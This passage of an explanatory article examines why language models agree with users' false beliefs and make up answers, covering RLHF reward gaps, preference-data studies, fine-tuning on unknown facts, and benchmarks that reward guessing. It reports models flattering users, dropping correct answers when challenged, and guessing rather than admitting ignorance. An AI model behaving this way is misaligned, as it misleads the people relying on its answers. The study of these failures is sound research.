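As before, r is the reward-model score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Suppose the supervised model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the first score minus the second:

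| Score of agreeing minus score of correcting | Agreement with β = 0.1 | Agreement with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 97% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.1 | 8% | 0.2% |

A gap of 0.1 means that labelers prefer agreement only 52.5% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that gap would still raise agreement from 20% to 97% if training reached the theoretical optimum. Real training stops well short of that, and real scores vary within each group, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but not its likely size. If corrections scored slightly higher instead, agreement would almost disappear by the same calculation.

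More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(r/β) across the starting model's answers. The exponential gives the highest scores by far the most weight, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Training barely changes a starting model that almost never agrees with false beliefs, because the model produces almost no agreeing answers to reinforce.

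One study measured how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user higher, on average, than a correction. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A model trained with PPO, the method used for InstructGPT, was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised version.

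On most of these prompts, the reward models favoured correcting the user, which helps explain why training had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers with Claude 2's preference model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, it became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already sycophantic beforehand, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must also have contributed.

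Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the gap exactly. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. The researchers did not test the method in training.

They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, since they may favour answers that share their misconceptions. InstructGPT's labelers mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts, which would make the problem milder if the conjecture is right. None of this measures sycophancy in InstructGPT.

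### Do people really prefer agreement?

The case against human labelers is weaker than it first looked, because agreeing with users is often right. Many of the things users say are true, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded how far the answers in three sets of human preferences agreed with the user, and how valid the users' claims were. The gap below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

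| Preference data | Gap overall | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, much of the preference for agreement was on valid claims. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is more worrying because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals and relationships. That fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own prompts, though the datasets differ in many other ways. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement in general from data in which agreement was usually correct.

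Outside these datasets, users do seem to reward sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the models more, and judged them less biased.

When language models rather than people judge the answers, the judges' instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, this model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge's instructions played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause trouble, so this modest effect may be larger than usual.

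### Fewer non-answers and more wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3 through the InstructGPT-style models to GPT-4. They also tested the LLaMA and BLOOM families, which include pairs of the same model with and without instruction training. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, each with 15 phrasings. They classified every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

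Instruction-trained models were correct more often and less sensitive to phrasing. They were also incorrect more often, because they avoided far fewer questions. For example, of 100 questions, a base model might answer 30 correctly and 30 wrongly and avoid 40, while the trained version might answer 55 correctly and 40 wrongly and avoid 5. People who checked the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

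Zhou and colleagues count any text that isn't an answer as avoidant, including a continuation that ignores the question, so GPT-3's avoidance does not show that it was cautious. Instruction training replaced these useless but harmless replies with answers, some of them wrong. Needless hedging also counts as avoidance, so the cannonball answer does not seem typical of how later models handle such tasks.

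No tested model was fully reliable, even on easy questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Users therefore could not rely on checking only the answers to hard questions.

### Which errors newer models still make

Newer models still change correct answers when users challenge them. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports a test in which researchers challenged the models' answers to 237 exam questions up to three times. GPT-4o changed 41 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 18 wrong ones. The counts were 43 and 10 for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and 38 and 17 for DeepSeek V3. All three would have scored higher if they had kept their original answers.

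More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. A conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person was not the user, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. Assistants that remember their users may therefore be more sycophantic than they appear in tests without such memories.

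False premises also remain a problem, at least in some settings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

*Can Large Language Models Truly Follow your Instructions?* found that larger versions of both GPT-3 and InstructGPT did worse than smaller ones on negated instructions, such as requests for a wrong answer instead of a right one. Much newer models showed a related weakness on the car-wash questions from 2026. Kalai and colleagues found that four recent models still produced false facts.

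## Why do newer models still guess?

Since InstructGPT, developers have trained models not to make things up, but the models still do it. Researchers have proposed two main reasons. One is that fine-tuning a model on answers it does not know teaches it to answer without knowledge. The other is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who picks the model with the best scores tends to pick one that guesses.

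### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made the argument about fine-tuning in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley (Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers off that graph. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model with this fact in its graph learns to answer from the graph. But if the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and "Solo" isn't in the graph, the model learns to produce a title whether or not it has one, even though the answer in the data is correct.

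Labelers cannot easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Answers written by another model have the same problem. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since it would be imitating a model that has learned more facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how unknown facts affect a base version of Google's PaLM 2. To identify these facts, they used ten few-shot prompts for each question and collected 17 answers per prompt, one by always taking the most probable token and 16 by sampling. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. 36% of the questions met this criterion, including one about where a place called Benedict is located.

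They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The facts in the training set did not help with the test questions, so any fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown facts had done a lot of damage:

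| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, at its peak → after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown: never right | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
| Weakly known: right only when sampling | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Partly known: top answer sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Well known: top answer always right | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |

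Across all the mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is known facts and the model has learned only those, the formula gives 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown facts too, the formula gives 36.4%.

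The damage also spread to kinds of question not in the training set, though it was smaller there, with a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown facts. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had argued.

### Habit or interference?

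In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models and offered a different explanation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when those unknown facts were left out of the training set.

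To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues had the model learn which country each of up to a million invented places belongs to. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model could not have known the answers for either kind, so both should have taught it to answer without knowledge. But with a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, they also tried names that were part realistic and part code. The loss in accuracy grew steadily as the model's internal representations of the names became more similar to those of real cities, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for realistic names.

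Their explanation is that the network stores similar subjects in overlapping ways. When it learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the same change to its weights affects its answer for Milan:

change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ≈ step size × effect on "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

A code has little overlap with Milan, so the last factor is small and Milan stays in Italy.

This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence against Schulman's argument. A habit learned on random codes might not extend to other questions. More importantly, Schulman's argument is mainly about whether a model declines questions it could never answer. None of these training sets contained "I don't know" as an answer, and the researchers measured whether the model still gave right answers to questions it had once answered correctly.

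The interference account suggests practical remedies. One is self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning uses a similar penalty. Self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Another remedy is to train only the attention layers, which kept accuracy on old facts at 93% but prevented the model from learning new ones.

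Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. The problem also occurs in realistic instruction tuning, then, at about half the size. InstructGPT's supervised stage ran for 16 passes without a self-distillation penalty, so it may have had the same problem, but nobody has measured this. Some developers have since taken precautions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose instruction-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

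### Training a model to decline

The most direct support for Schulman's argument comes from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who took a training set of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The table gives percentages of all test questions, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Stopped | Right | Wrong | Declined |
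|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | at the peak | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The correct answer | after 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | at the peak | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | after 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the peak, the new labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and right answers by about 7. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced right answers by about 18 points, so the model had learned to pick out many of the questions it would get wrong. Long training also did less harm.

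Gekhman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kang and others, who found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those training responses were confident, the model's will be too.

These results cover short factual questions about the same kinds of fact as the training set. Users also ask other kinds of questions, and models trained to decline have not done so reliably. The model from the 2025 reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier declined unanswerable questions only when the prompt told it to. Cheang and colleagues' model learned to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, but did so far less often when the error came from a strong association.

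Schulman thought that imitating examples could teach a model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, but that teaching it when to do so would take reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on rankings is poorly suited to this because it predicts which of two answers is better but gives little information about how much better. Whether a model should answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

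### When is a guess worth it?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if more than this likely to be right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

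The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. This is a misprint, since its formula, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, gives 3.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even an unlikely guess is worth making. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained to decline therefore scores lower than one that always answers. In the experiment with "I don't know" labels, the model that declines would score 36.3 points per 100 questions, compared with 43.0 for the model that always answers. If each wrong answer lost more than about 0.2 points, the model that declines would score higher.

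Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards to see how common such scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a model may score higher on WildBench too by making something up than by saying it doesn't know.

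The survey covers only ten tests, and admitting ignorance is more relevant to some than to others. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. But the tests were influential, and developers often quote their results when they release a model.

### Two small OpenAI models

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once without mentioning the scoring, and once telling the models to always make a best guess.

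| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini would rank first by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The pattern is the same in Kalai and colleagues' post for OpenAI, which takes its figures from the GPT-5 system card. The newer model was wrong on 26% of questions and o4-mini on 75%, but o4-mini was again slightly more accurate.

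When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. Its refusals were therefore well chosen on the whole, but ordinary accuracy scoring counted them as failures.

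### Telling models how they will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a test question that includes its own scoring rule. They tried it with the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table shows the average score without the check before each arrow and with the check after it.

| Model | No rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
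|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check made all four models look worse under ordinary accuracy scoring, which would have given a developer a reason not to use it. With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9.

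The gains in the middle column are less impressive than they look because they come from a different remedy. Declining to answer makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the check to have the model choose the better of its two answers.

A penalty also works when models are not told about it. When Kalai and colleagues scored the ordinary answers with a hidden penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores as well. Stating the penalty lets models adapt to it. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told about the penalty and 0.05 when not told, and Grok 4 scored 0.22 and 0.02. Still, all four models answered too often under heavier penalties.

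### Do the tests cause the guessing?

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores on most tests, but not that this is why models guess. The experiment on the four models measured how a remedy changes their scores, and no one retrained a model under different scoring. Kalai and colleagues accept in their post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose.

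Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive more directly, without any leaderboard. A verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else applies accuracy scoring during training. If a model usually declines a question but sometimes guesses, and one guess in twenty is right, only guesses are ever rewarded, so training makes guessing more common.

Kalai and colleagues also name limits of their proposal. Users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be, so a model that responds well to a stated penalty may still respond poorly in ordinary conversation. The right penalty also varies, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Finally, sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1934, but I'm not certain", which is often the most useful reply.

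Some influential tests now penalize errors, which allows a rough check on the argument. In their notes on a lecture by Kalai, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) report that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the same scoring. According to The Decoder, the company added it to its main index of model intelligence in a revision that dropped MMLU-Pro. It is now one of nine tests in that index (Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

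Some models released since then have not become more cautious. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when it was unsure (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*). Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by about as much, from roughly 22% to 24%, so the net score stayed the same.

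This fits the arithmetic, because with a penalty of 1, a guess raises the expected score whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A harsher penalty would have favoured the older model. But one test among nine may have little influence on how developers train models, so these results neither confirm the argument nor count much against it.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Hallucination rates for recent models range from a few per cent to over 90%, partly because benchmark makers divide by different things. SimpleQA results usually give wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

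hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A very knowledgeable model can have a high rate by this definition because few questions remain in the denominator. The table applies three definitions to the same results. The AA-Omniscience figures, except for 54%, 79% and 88%, are approximations calculated from published scores.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
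|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 21% | 77% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16% | 21% | 57% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AA-Omniscience | 54% | 41% | 43% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2's rate in the last column is more than twice GPT-5-mini's, yet it gave a smaller share of wrong answers overall. The tests differ, so these figures can't be used to compare the two models, but they show how much the definition matters. Specialist reports also confuse the definitions. For example, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes Gemini 3 Pro's 88% as a share of all answers, which is impossible because the model was right 54% of the time.

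The definitions measure different things. The share of given answers that are wrong shows how often a reply will mislead someone. The definition used for AA-Omniscience shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, which is closest to the question of why models still guess.

### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 and the highest net score, 67. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, and only five models in the comparison scored above zero, which means they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026 and most models' scores fell as a result.

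Much of this progress came from broader factual knowledge. When Fable 5.2 did not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. That rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5, up 14 points from its predecessor, and 73% for Fable 5.1.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates on the current version, at 4% each. Recent models can therefore decline nearly every question they would otherwise get wrong, if their developers train or configure them to. But a low rate alone is not enough to recommend a model, because a useless model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of just 1% on the older version of the test (Artificial Analysis).

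### Web search

AA-Omniscience measures factual recall, so its rates are a poor guide to how often an assistant that looks things up will be wrong. Search can supply facts that pretraining leaves out. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each made up a different title. R1 and Llama 4 also named the wrong university. A single search would probably have found the correct title.

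The 2025 preprint cites several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but explains why search does not remove the incentive to guess. Some facts are not on the web, such as the birthday of a person who never published it. If a search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for admitting this, guessing still has a higher expected score. Search also does little to prevent errors that do not come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

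When a model has documents to work from, it hallucinates if it makes a statement they don't support, as InstructGPT did when it invented information in closed-domain tasks. Artificial Analysis now penalizes this error in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work. Three judges compare each piece of work with the case documents, and a single material hallucination reduces its credit to zero, even if it meets every other requirement.
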